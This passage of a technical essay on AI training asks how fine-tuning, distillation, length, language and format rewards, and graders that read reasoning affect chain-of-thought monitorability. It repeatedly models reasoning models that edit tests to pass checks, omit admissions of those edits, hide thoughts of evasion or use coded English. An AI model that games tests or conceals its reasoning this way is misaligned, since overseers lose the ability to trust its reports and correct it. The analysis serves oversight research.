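*GLM-5* (2026), the report on a large open-weight model, mentions rejection sampling and a filter for difficult problems for fine-tuning, but gives no list of rules for the reasoning text like Qwen3's. In coding and agent tasks, the developer uses the loss mask more selectively, keeping the parts of an episode where the model went wrong but leaving them out of the loss, so that the model can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

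Masking the mistakes looks better for monitoring than deleting them, since the examples still show things going wrong and the model noticing. Much depends on where the mask begins, because if it covers the reasoning that led to a wrong action, the model gets no practice in announcing such actions either.

### Teaching a model to reason about a safety policy

In most of these recipes, filters affect safety-relevant reasoning by accident. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, trains that reasoning directly. In its supervised half, the developer puts a safety policy in the prompt and has a reasoning model respond to requests that the policy covers. The model's reasoning refers to the policy and applies it to the case. The developer then filters the responses for quality, removes the policy from the prompts, and fine-tunes a student model on the remaining prompts, reasoning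 and answers. The student learns to recall the relevant rules and reason from them when they are not in the prompt.

The loss is the same cross-entropy loss as in any cold start, but the examples teach the model what to write in the situations where an overseer most wants a candid record. This can help the overseer, because if the model names the rule it is applying, the overseer can check whether it chose the right rule and whether the output complies.

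The risk is that choosing good examples filters out reasoning that reveals a model's willingness to consider evasion. For example, two responses might both refuse a dangerous request, one after citing the rule and the other after a paragraph of reasoning about how to meet the request without anyone noticing. The second reveals more about the model, but a developer building a dataset of exemplary safety reasoning would naturally choose the first. A model trained on such data may stop being inclined to consider evasion, or it may only stop writing about it. The training loss is equally low in both cases, so a developer can't use the training curve to distinguish them.

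Later reinforcement learning could separate the two if it penalised evasion in the output. But if a judge also scored the reasoning, training would again reward the same appearance.

### Distillation from a teacher

Everything above also applies to distillation when it means fine-tuning on a teacher's responses. The six smaller models in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* were first distilled this way, using responses that larger Qwen3 models wrote with and without reasoning. In a second phase, called on-policy distillation, the small models wrote the text and a larger one supplied the token probabilities. According to the report, distillation took a tenth of the computing time of the full four-stage process and gave better results. Bürger and colleagues found that some facts influenced a diagnosis by Qwen3-8B without appearing in its reasoning. Qwen3-8B is one of the six distilled models, so it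 may have learned some of these omissions from its teacher.

On-policy distillation became much more prominent in 2026. In *GLM-5*, it is the last stage of training. The report reuses its reinforcement learning formula but replaces the advantage with a comparison between two models at each token:

```
A_t = log [ π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_student(y_t | x, y_<t) ]
```

Suppose the student begins an admission with a word it gave a probability of 0.20. If the teacher gives that word 0.02, the advantage is log(0.02 / 0.20) = −2.30, and training makes the word less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.40, the advantage is +0.69, and training makes it more likely. When the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. Under GRPO, by contrast, every token in an attempt has the same advantage.

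*DeepSeek-V4* replaces its predecessor's mixed reinforcement learning stage with this kind of training. It compares the student's and teacher's full probability distributions over the next token, because estimates from the sampled token alone are noisy and often make training unstable. The loss for each teacher is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution departs from the teacher's, averaged over text that the student generates.

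This measure is asymmetric. At a point where a model either writes an admission or doesn't, the loss is about 0.05 if the teacher writes one 5% of the time and the student never does. The loss is about 0.15 if the student writes one 5% of the time and the teacher only 0.1%. Training therefore corrects an unusually candid student more strongly than an unusually silent one, although the gap in probability is nearly the same.

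Whether on-policy distillation counts as pressure on the reasoning depends on which part of the definition one stresses. The loss is computed on the reasoning tokens themselves, so it acts on the reasoning directly. But at this stage nobody judges what the reasoning contains, and there may be no grader at all. Matching the teacher's probabilities trains the student towards whatever the teacher's own training selected for.

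DeepSeek-V4's developer trained specialist models with different length penalties for different levels of reasoning effort, then distilled them into one student. The student can pick up their brevity without being trained with a length penalty itself. Similarly, if graders had read a teacher's reasoning, the student could pick up the effects of that grading even if no grader read its own reasoning. Because the student learns mathematics and programming from different teachers, candid reasoning in one field is weak evidence of candid reasoning in the other.

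Distillation can also reverse earlier damage. The teachers in *GLM-5* are checkpoints of the same model from the end of its earlier stages, and each is used with the prompts from its own reinforcement learning. If preference training, which comes late in that pipeline, made the reasoning on mathematics problems more guarded, distillation from the earlier mathematics checkpoint should reverse that. On ordinary chat prompts, the teacher would be the model that had just finished preference training, so distillation would not reverse the change.

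A stage's name does not reliably show how it affects the chain of thought. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) formulates its distillation from several teachers as a form of on-policy reinforcement learning. A reader checking such a recipe for graders could miss this stage, or look for a reward on the reasoning instead of examining the teachers' training. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, the teacher also supplies a target for every token, but the preceding fine-tuning is meant to align the model's reasoning style too, so the model goes through two successive imitation stages before the first reward.

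### Omissions that pass from model to model

Developers now train many models partly on text from earlier models, which could pass concealment on to later ones. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, describes this risk in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a later model might inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. The effects on the earlier model could be very hard to find in retrospect. The review considers it plausible that this matters more for monitoring than the small amount of accidental grading it was written to assess.

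The size of the problem depends on whether developers also filter the reasoning in each generation, because copying alone keeps the ratio of stated to silent hacks roughly the same. In the worked count above, the filter kept 10% of the stated hacks and 90% of the silent ones, which cut the ratio by a factor of nine, from 3 to 1 in the original attempts to 1 to 3 in the training data. If the next model reproduced that ratio and the developer filtered its attempts in the same way, the ratio would fall to 1 to 27, and under 4% of hacks would be stated. Real filters are presumably much less selective, but a preference too weak to notice in one generation can add up over several.

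There is also evidence that generated data changes reasoning in other ways, since OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle links it to higher controllability.

A reader commenting on the Redwood Research review suggests that even traces from a perfectly monitorable model might teach a student that reasoning ought to look nice. But without such traces, the student would start from the habits of ordinary model outputs, which may be no more faithful. The commenter tentatively concludes that fine-tuning probably matters little in either direction if it comes before reinforcement learning and doesn't cause broader misalignment.

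The argument works best for reasoning that a model needs. If the example traces skip steps that the student has to write out to solve hard problems, reinforcement learning will reward the attempts that restore them. The argument works less well for optional remarks, such as mentioning a hint. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, so a reward for correct answers doesn't encourage it to start doing so, and whatever habit it learned from the examples is likely to remain.

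Pronoun use in DeepSeek's models supports this. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no cold start, tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek-R1, whose cold-start examples were in the first person, uses "I" more often, even after two rounds of reinforcement learning. This isn't a clean test, because the second round of fine-tuning may have refreshed the habit. But the choice of pronoun, like an admission that the model could leave out, has almost no effect on whether an answer is correct.

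The comment's conclusion also depends on imitation coming before reinforcement learning. In *GLM-5* and *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation comes last, so no later reward can correct the habits the model learns from its teachers.

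## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: format, language and length rewards

Most of the reinforcement learning that follows a cold start is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. The developers of *DeepSeek-R1* had the model put its final number in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could find it. The core of the reward is

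```
r_acc = 1 if the answer passes the check, 0 otherwise
```

This formula leaves out the reasoning, mainly for practical reasons. A problem with one correct number has many good derivations, and no answer key lists them all, so a developer would need another neural network to score them. DeepSeek's team decided against neural reward models for these tasks, including ones that score only the result, because it had seen models learn to exploit such reward models in long training runs. It also left the content of the reasoning unconstrained to see what would develop.

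The reasoning still changed a great deal. As DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. No grader rewarded the word, so attempts that contained it presumably succeeded more often. Around the same time, at step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt, which may have given the model more room to reconsider its work.

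Developers rarely use the accuracy reward alone. They most often add terms for format, language and length, each of which depends on the reasoning text in a different way.

### Format rewards

A format reward pays the model for putting its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was the sum of the two terms with equal weight:

```
R = r_acc + r_format
```

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) gave the format term a weight of only 0.1. The weight matters mostly at the start of training, because once all the attempts in a group use the markers correctly, they earn the same format reward, which cancels out when the advantages are computed.

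The program that computes the format reward checks for the markers around the reasoning, but any text between them earns the same score. The reward therefore trains the model to mark clearly where its reasoning starts and ends, and puts almost no pressure on what it writes in between. The markers also help oversight, because a developer needs them to remove the reasoning before a later grader sees the answer.

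A format reward does not control how a model divides its work between the reasoning section and the answer. The model can close the reasoning section early and continue working in the answer. Another reward term can encourage this if it penalises only the reasoning section.

### Rewarding a single language

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added a language-consistency reward, computed from the reasoning:

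```
r_lang = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought
```

The team added this fraction to the reward in both rounds of reinforcement learning, which puts direct pressure on the reasoning. If 50 of 1,000 words are Chinese, the reward drops by 0.05. The same 50 words in a chain of 5,000 lower it by only 0.01, so a model can also raise its reward by padding its reasoning.

The formula rewards vocabulary regardless of meaning. "I will change the test" earns the full reward in English, as does an honest derivation, so the model has no particular reason to hide a plan. English words used as a private code also earn the full reward. The reward can therefore keep reasoning in a language that overseers know without ensuring that the words carry their usual meaning.

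To measure the term's effect, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter distilled model with and without it. Language consistency fell gradually during training without the term and stayed stable with it. The term left mathematics performance about the same and made coding performance slightly worse. The team accepted the drop in coding performance because people prefer readable reasoning.

### Length penalties

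Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers also reward brevity. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) listed a length penalty among its methods for getting good results from short reasoning. Newer recipes such as DeepSeek-V4's also use length penalties.

A uniform penalty has an obvious flaw, which is that it also punishes long reasoning on problems that need it. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, apply a penalty only to problems that the model has already mastered. For attempt i in a group, the reward is

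```
r_i = c_i − g · (l_i − l_med) / (l_max − l_med)
```

Here c_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, l_i is the length of the attempt, and l_med and l_max are the median and maximum lengths in the group. The fraction is zero for attempts at or below the median length, and for all attempts when the median equals the maximum. The gate g is 1 if every attempt in the group is correct and 0 otherwise, which stops the model from gaining reward by giving very short answers to problems it can't yet solve.

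Suppose four correct attempts take 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens. The median is 700, so the penalties are 0, 0, 0.33 and 1, and the longest attempt earns no reward despite its correct answer. Lengths of 1,000, 1,002, 1,004 and 1,006 would give the same penalties, because the penalty depends on where an attempt falls within its group, not on how many extra tokens it uses.

The penalty depends only on token count, but it can still penalise a model for admitting what it did. Suppose a model makes four attempts at repairing a program, edits the tests instead each time, and the checking program marks all four correct. Three attempts take 500 tokens. The fourth is identical except for an added 12-token sentence disclosing the edit. The median is 500 and the maximum 512, so the fourth attempt gets a penalty of 1. After normalisation, its advantage is −1.73, and the other three get +0.58 each.

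Real attempts differ in length by far more than 12 tokens, so a single sentence seldom decides the outcome. But an extra sentence always adds length, and over many groups the penalty favours attempts that leave it out. The gate partly protects steps that the answer depends on, because a model that drops them starts to fail, but it doesn't protect optional remarks.

Li and colleagues apply the length penalty to the reasoning and the answer together, so the model can't avoid it by moving its reasoning into the answer. A format reward alone doesn't prevent this. The penalty also shortens explanations to the user.

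In one experiment, MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, was trained with a length penalty on mathematics alone. Its responses were 19% shorter at one checkpoint and 37.5% shorter at a later one, with accuracy down 0.3 and 2.7 points respectively. Responses outside mathematics also became shorter. At a checkpoint that had lost 3 points on AIME, they were 32% shorter on coding problems and 23% shorter on instruction-following prompts. A developer who reports a length penalty only for mathematics may therefore also have shortened the reasoning on coding tasks, where an overseer would look for signs that the model had edited the tests.

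Outputs regain some of their length when the length penalty stops. In another run, after 20 steps of compression, MiMo-7B-RL's outputs were 16% shorter than the original length. After another 90 steps of training on accuracy alone, they were 3% shorter. Training for accuracy doesn't reward the model for restoring optional remarks, whether it learned to omit them from a length penalty or from examples.

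The other common design is a fixed limit. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, whose last stage of training was reinforcement learning in real and synthetic environments. A blog summary of that report, also titled *Kimi K2*, describes a maximum token budget for each sample, enforced throughout reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, a budget B works like this:

```
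R = r_acc if l ≤ B, and 0 or a penalty if l > B
```

With a budget of 1,000 tokens, attempts of 400 and 990 tokens earn the same reward, so an admission doesn't lower the reward unless it takes the attempt over the limit. How much pressure a budget puts on the reasoning depends on how tight it is for the task, which a reader can judge only from the number of tokens allowed. The gated penalty has no fixed target. It recomputes the median length from the model's latest attempts, so the target falls as the attempts get shorter.

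How a developer enforces a length limit also affects training. When Li and colleagues cut attempts off at the target length instead of penalising them gradually, training became unstable. Accuracy collapsed, responses got longer on average, and many contained meaningless repetition.

### What compression did to GPT-OSS-120B

Bakker and Anwar measured how much an overseer loses when a model is trained with a length penalty. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with the gated penalty on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The run was short, with 200 steps of two questions each and eight attempts per question.

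They then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge the reasoning on two scales from 0 to 4. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Legibility measures whether a person could follow it without help. The monitorability score for a chain of thought is the geometric mean of the two:

```
M = √(coverage × legibility)
```

A chain with a coverage of 3 and a legibility of 4 scores 3.46. If either is zero, the score is zero, because perfectly clear text is useless to a monitor if it leaves out the reasoning. The test sets were GPQA-Diamond (a harder part of GPQA), the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and MMLU-Pro (a broad set of exam questions).

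| Test set | Steps | Median length (tokens) | Coverage | Monitorability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 0 | 881 | 3.670 | 3.794 | 50.4% |
| | 100 | 367 | 3.394 | 3.617 | 46.5% |
| | 200 | 261 | 3.235 | 3.480 | 44.3% |
| AIME | 0 | 2,646 | 3.783 | 3.869 | 77.9% |
| | 100 | 1,583 | 3.579 | 3.734 | 60.8% |
| | 200 | 1,255 | 3.413 | 3.628 | 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0 | 258 | 3.927 | 3.958 | 78.6% |
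| | 100 | 115 | 3.849 | 3.910 | 76.7% |
| | 200 | 89 | 3.793 | 3.872 | 75.5% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning became 70% shorter and its monitorability score fell by 8%. Judging from the averages, legibility fell by roughly 0.2 points and coverage by more than 0.4. The shortened reasoning was still mostly readable but left out steps.

For each token removed, monitorability fell about 2.5 times as much in the second hundred steps as in the first hundred on AIME, nearly 4 times as much on GPQA-Diamond, and over 4 times as much on MMLU-Pro. The first cuts probably removed mostly repetition. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a mild length penalty is much less worrying than an aggressive one.

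The score fell more among the worst cases than on average. When Bakker and Anwar took the lowest-scoring of four chains for each GPQA-Diamond question, it dropped from 3.639 to 3.141.

The experiment may overstate the harm of an ordinary length penalty. The model lost 19 points of accuracy on AIME, probably far more than a developer would accept, and Li and colleagues recommend stopping as soon as accuracy starts a sustained decline. A further training stage also recovered part of the lost monitorability.

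But the score may understate a different kind of harm, because it measures only whether a reader could get from the reasoning to the output. The questions were also ordinary exam questions, with no planted hints and little reason for the model to misbehave. A chain of thought can score 4 for coverage and still omit the model's aim of pleasing the user, if the stated steps are enough to reach the answer. The experiment didn't test whether mentions of such aims disappeared.

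### When reinforcement learning makes reasoning easier to monitor

Training on checkable answers can also make reasoning more informative without directly rewarding informativeness. Earlier studies had noticed this in the first part of RLVR training, and Xiong and colleagues tested how general it is. They used two small models that had already been through a cold start, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They rewarded only accuracy and format, and limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens. They trained separate copies for 800 steps on mathematics, code, science or instruction following, and others on mixtures.

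Their main test adds a misleading hint to a question. The hint might be that a Stanford professor favours answer B, or a piece of code that appears to reveal the answer key. A monitor model then judges from the reasoning whether the hint influenced the answer. The score combines the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches with the share of other answers that it correctly leaves alone:

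```
catch rate = P(flagged | hint followed) ÷ ((p1 − p0) / p1)
score = catch rate × √(TNR without hint × TNR with hint not followed)
```

Here p1 and p0 are the probabilities of the hinted answer with and without the hint, TNR is the share of cases that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and the catch rate can't exceed 1. Suppose the hint raises the probability of answer B from 10% to 60%. One in six of the B answers would have occurred anyway, so the hint accounts for the other five sixths. If the monitor flags half of the B answers, its catch rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.833 = 0.6. If both TNRs are 0.9, the score is 0.54.

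The table shows gains in this score, averaged over the two models on code, science and part of the general-knowledge tests. The early column is the largest gain over the starting model in the first 300 steps, and the late column is the further gain over that peak.

| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
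| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early column uses the best checkpoint, so random variation between checkpoints would produce some gain even if training had no effect. The differences between datasets are therefore more informative than the fact that every early figure is positive. Training reduced monitorability on some tests; for example, Qwen3-4B trained on science became slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code.

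Instruction-following data helped even when it came last. Models trained for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and then for 600 on instruction following reached the highest peaks, 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller model. Models trained on all four kinds at once reached 0.633 and 0.500, but they had 400 fewer steps. The order of the data therefore made almost no difference for Qwen3-4B.

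Scores on ordinary tasks rose in most runs, but their correlation with monitorability was weak and sometimes negative, so greater ability doesn't explain the pattern. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the constraints in instruction-following tasks push a model to connect its reasoning with its output. They also found that more monitorable checkpoints tended to produce less random text, as if they were using a narrower set of reasoning patterns. This may be why very hard problems gave poor results. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, where it rarely produced a correct answer for training to reinforce.

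Instruction-following data may help for a less encouraging reason. The hints in these tests are part of the prompt, and a model that has learned to attend closely to its prompt will tend to mention whatever is in it, including a hint. The internal measurements fit this account. Monitorability rose with attention to the prompt, from both the reasoning and the answer, but fell with attention from the answer to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability.

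The check was to change the conclusion at the end of a piece of reasoning and see whether the answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, this measure agreed well with the main score on most tasks, but for the smaller model the agreement was uneven. The gains are therefore probably partly real, but they are better evidence that a model will mention a hint than that it will disclose a plan of its own, such as editing the tests. They also don't show how well a model could control its reasoning if instructed to, an ability that reinforcement learning can increase.

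When Xiong and colleagues raised the length limit in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the smaller model's average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29. They suggest that a looser limit encourages diffuse reasoning that is harder to monitor. This seems to contradict the compression experiment, but the two experiments applied different pressures and used different measures. A fixed limit has no effect on an attempt well below it, while the gated penalty keeps rewarding attempts for being shorter than the median. One measure is based on missing steps and the other on mentions of a hint. An overseer therefore can't tell from length alone whether reasoning is informative, and needs to know how the developer made it short.

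### Drift and the case for a readability reward

The accuracy reward is the same for a clear derivation and an unreadable one that reach the same answer. If a model happens to mix languages or use a private shorthand, and this works slightly better, training will reinforce it. The resulting gradual loss of readability is often called drift.

Many recipes penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, which should slow drift. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero team used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. The penalty could therefore limit how fast the reasoning changed, but not how far it changed in total. Readers can infer little about drift from such a penalty unless the developer also reports whether the reference stayed fixed.

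A developer can respond by rewarding readability, but this puts direct pressure on the reasoning. The argument for doing so is that a monitor can't use text it can't understand. A rule such as DeepSeek's also doesn't penalise any particular thought, so it gives a model no incentive to conceal a hack. In the 7-billion-parameter test, the rule worked with little loss of performance.

The argument against rewarding language consistency is that if coding performance falls slightly when the model has to keep to one language, the mixed-language text was probably useful. The model then has an incentive to follow the rule but keep the useful part in another form, perhaps by giving ordinary English words unusual meanings. The DeepSeek experiment doesn't show that this happened, and its measure of language consistency couldn't have detected it. Overseers also lose a warning sign, because gibberish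 shows them that the reasoning has become hard to monitor, while fluent text that no longer describes the computation doesn't.

The risk depends largely on how the developer defines readability. A program that counts words in a given language doesn't restrict what the model writes in that language. A language model asked to score clarity may also penalise awkward admissions, as a judge that filters training examples can.

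A developer who only wants to give users something pleasant to read can show them a separate summary and leave the reasoning alone. An overseer, however, needs to read the reasoning itself. If that reasoning would otherwise become unreadable, a narrow language reward seems reasonable, provided the developer also tests whether the words still mean what they appear to mean. The case for the reward is weaker where the reasoning stays legible without it, because the developer would be adding pressure to prevent a problem the model may not have.

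## Reinforcement learning with graders that may read the reasoning

A program can check a number or run tests, but it can't judge whether an apology letter is tactful or a refusal was justified. For such work, developers use learned graders, which are either reward models or language models given a marking scheme. Preference training and safety training depend on these graders. They are also common in training on general tasks and in training agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps.

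Korbak and colleagues describe reasoning that nobody supervises directly. In these stages, that description is safe to rely on only if the developer removes the reasoning before the grader receives the episode.

### Why a developer might include the reasoning

A learned grader usually receives the user's request, the model's response, and often a reference answer or a list of criteria. *Thinking Without Words* (2026), a paper on reasoning with abstract tokens, publishes a typical grading prompt, written for OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The grader gives a score from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and the absence of harmful content. The text to be scored goes under the heading "Assistant Response to Evaluate", which doesn't specify whether the software inserts only the answer or the whole episode, including the reasoning. If a developer inserted the whole episode,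 the clarity criterion would apply to the reasoning too.

Developers have several reasons to show graders the reasoning. A model can refuse to explain how to make a poison after working out the recipe in its reasoning, and a grader that sees only the refusal would miss the recipe. Some tasks have no correct answer to check, so the quality of the reasoning is one of the few things a grader can assess. Including the reasoning is also easier than removing it, because a model writes its reasoning and answer as one string, and separating them requires code that finds the closing marker and handles episodes where the marker is missing. Developers can also include the reasoning by accident, as Anthropic has disclosed it did in some of its training.

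One reason to leave the reasoning out of the grader's input is to save compute. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report on training agents for many kinds of application, describes computing rewards with language models as a primary bottleneck in scaling up this kind of training. If an episode has 20,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, a grader that reads both has to process 41 times as much of the model's text as one that reads only the answer.

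### Preference and safety training

The second round of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* is the clearest published case, because only one of its two reward models scored the reasoning. The helpfulness model scored only the output (the final summary), which DeepSeek's team said would minimise interference with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the reasoning and the summary together, to catch risks, biases and harmful content that arose during generation.

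The team also trained the two models differently. For helpfulness, DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of responses to a prompt four times, with their order randomised. The team kept only the pairs whose scores differed by more than 1 on average, which left 66,000. The preferred and rejected responses in these pairs had similar lengths overall. For harmlessness, the team collected responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and trained the reward model to classify one response at a time.

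Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, so the harmlessness model, which read the reasoning, scored only part of the data. The preference rewards also applied only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. If each step still used 32 questions, as in the first round, those steps covered at most 12,800 questions, only some of them safety prompts. The direct pressure from the harmlessness model was therefore probably modest, but it came at the end of training, so no later stage could reverse it.

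A single safety score can't distinguish reasoning that is harmful to show users from reasoning that an overseer would want to see. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request, but first writes out usable instructions in its reasoning, which are harmful if users can read them. In another episode, it refuses after writing "I could get around the rule by calling this fiction", which does no harm and is useful for an overseer to see. If the classifier marks both episodes as unsafe, training discourages both kinds of reasoning.

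DeepSeek kept the preference stage short because longer training led to reward hacking. As the helpfulness model's score rose, performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The helpfulness model never saw the reasoning, so hiding the reasoning from a grader doesn't prevent reward hacking.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment has a supervised stage that teaches a model to reason about a safety policy, and a reinforcement learning stage. In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge model with the policy in its prompt scores the trained model's responses. The judge that filtered the supervised examples could read their reasoning, but OpenAI hid the reasoning from the judge during reinforcement learning to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning.

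The judge sees only the output, so it can penalise an evasive answer but can't reward the model for leaving thoughts about evasion out of its reasoning. This limits any damage from the supervised stage but doesn't repair it, because the judge doesn't reward the model for restoring thoughts it has already learned to omit. A developer can therefore truthfully say that "the reward model did not see the chain of thought" even if the method trained directly on the reasoning one stage earlier.

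OpenAI and DeepSeek also faced different problems. OpenAI can show users of its hosted models a summary and withhold the raw reasoning. DeepSeek published its model's weights, so anyone can run the model and read its reasoning, and DeepSeek cannot filter it first. It is reasonable to treat hazardous instructions in that reasoning as part of what the developer delivers. A narrower grader that checked only for usable instructions would address that concern while putting less pressure on the model's remarks about its own intentions.

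### General tasks

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes a large reasoning model whose reinforcement learning began with tasks that rules could check and gradually mixed in 25,000 general tasks. For general tasks with an objective answer that could be phrased in many ways, a generative reward model (a language model that writes a judgement) scored the response against a reference answer on a five-grade scale. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, the grader gave −1, 0 or 1 if the response was worse than, similar to or better than a reference answer.

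MiniMax's team found that the grader gave higher scores to longer outputs even when a concise one might have been better. They varied the grader's training data, added adversarial examples and changed its architecture, but these fixes often failed once reinforcement learning began. A small bias is enough to cause this. Suppose the grader compares a long response with an equally good reference and scores the long one +1 in 55% of cases and −1 in 45%. The average advantage of length is only 0.1. This is easy to overlook in a test of the grader's accuracy, but it pushes the model towards longer outputs at every training step.

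The team then monitored the bias during training by checking whether the model was writing more without solving more tasks or reasoning more deeply. When they detected this, they recalibrated the grader. They also used reward shaping, clipping and normalisation to make the reward less sensitive to superficial features.

This grader very likely read the reasoning. The report discusses the bias under a heading about long chains of thought, refers to the difficulty of assessing "such CoT responses", and says that the grader favoured length regardless of the quality of the reasoning. But it doesn't list the grader's inputs, so this is an inference.

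If the inference is right, the pressure on MiniMax-M1's reasoning changed each time the team recalibrated the grader, so no single description of the reward covers the whole stage. The team could correct the length bias because length is easy to count. A slight bias against admissions would have been much harder to notice, and none of the metrics the team describes would have detected it.

The general stage in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* covers more than 20 tasks, each with its own scoring criteria. Some tasks use rule-based checks. For others, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scores the "response" against a reference answer. When there is no reference answer, a reward model trained on human preferences scores the response.

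The report uses "response" in two senses. In its account of how the team filtered the cold-start data, a response includes both the thinking and a summary that may contradict it. In its description of the model's required output format, special markers separate the thinking from the response. The graders read the reasoning if they grade responses in the first sense, but not the second.

Some outside readers assume that Qwen's graders read the model's reasoning, because anyone can see an open-weight model's reasoning and the developer has to comply with the Chinese government's rules on content. That is a guess about the developer's motive. One could also guess that the graders read only answers, because Qwen3 can answer without thinking and such a grader can treat both modes alike. Neither guess is strong enough to settle the question.

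*GLM-4.5* (2025) and *GLM-5* also don't specify whether the graders saw the reasoning. For GLM-4.5, annotators compared "model responses" for instruction following, safety and factual correctness, and the developer trained a reward model on their choices. A further stage penalised language mixing, heavy repetition and formatting mistakes. These often appeared in less than 1% of outputs, so the developer collected prompts that were likely to trigger them. The report doesn't specify whether mixed languages in the reasoning were also penalised.

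GLM-5's developer scored responses for basic correctness, including logical consistency; emotional intelligence, including empathy and a natural human style; and quality on the particular task. It combined rules with two kinds of learned grader, outcome reward models and generative reward models. The generative models are noisier but harder to exploit through superficial patterns. *GLM-5* doesn't specify whether the graders received the reasoning. A grader that applied the emotional intelligence criterion to the reasoning would reward the model for sounding empathetic there, regardless of what it was working out.

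### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria that a grader marks one by one. In the simplest version, the reward is

```
R = Σ w_k · s_k
```

where s_k is the score on criterion k and w_k is its weight. Rubrics let developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with no single correct answer, and the results explain their appeal. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports on training GLM 4.6, a model with 355 billion parameters, on simulated customer-support tasks with rubric-based rewards. After one pass through the data, its success rate on unseen tasks from the same environment rose by 11.4 percentage points. It also rose by 6.8 points on Toolathlon, a benchmark whose tasks include managing servers and grading coursework.

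The paper lists structured, professional communication among the skills the model acquired. If skills learned from a customer-support rubric carry over to server management, a habit of writing professional-sounding reasoning could presumably carry over too, though the experiment didn't test this. A grader that reads the reasoning could therefore matter even if it covers only one kind of task.

It is easier to tell whether grading puts pressure on the chain of thought with a published rubric than with a reward model, because a reader can check whether each criterion can be graded from the output alone. "States the correct refund amount" can be, but "Considers the customer's history before deciding" gives the grader a reason to look at the reasoning, and a model without visible reasoning could hardly satisfy it.

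A learned grader can also score some episodes of tasks that a recipe lists as rule-checked. *AgentOmnia* describes a router that assigns each episode to rule-based checks, rubric scoring or both. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the episode instead. *AgentOmnia* does not state whether this judge receives the reasoning.

### Process supervision

Process supervision scores the steps of an episode, either alongside its result or instead of it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes outcome reward models, which assign a reward at the final answer, from process reward models, which assign rewards along the way. The usual argument for process reward models is that checking only the answer also reinforces mistakes that happen to lead to a correct answer. If two sign errors cancel out, for example, a grader that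 checks each line can still penalise the first error where it occurs.

The opposing view is that feedback on results alone is enough for a powerful model to find effective ways of reasoning. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of agent training, describes this as the hypothesis behind outcome rewards. These rewards are sparse but unambiguous.

Recent recipes apply process supervision to the reasoning on purpose. *Genesis* (2026) trains models to reason about images. It splits each response into reasoning steps and an answer, and a judge model checks adjacent steps for contradictions and circular reasoning and gives a consistency score between 0 and 1. The full reward combines the answer, the rubric and the format:

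```
R = α_ans · r_ans + α_rub · r_rub + α_fmt · r_fmt,   α_ans > α_rub > α_fmt > 0
```

If each component ranges from 0 to 1 and two responses have the same format score, the ordering of the weights means a correct answer with the worst reasoning score still beats a wrong answer with the best one. But this ordering doesn't protect honest reasoning when the check on the answer is flawed.

Suppose a developer uses this kind of reward for program repair, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the consistency score as the whole rubric term. In one attempt, the model examines the function, then states that it will change the tests and does so. The judge treats the change of plan as a partial contradiction and gives a consistency score of 0.6. In another attempt, the model reasons about the function without contradicting itself and changes the tests without mentioning it. This attempt scores 1 for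 consistency because the judge compares reasoning steps only with each other. Two honest attempts also score 1 for consistency but fail the tests.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Stated hack | 0.60 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.88 | +0.77 |
| Unstated hack | 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 1.00 | +1.21 |
| Each honest failure | 0 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | −0.99 |

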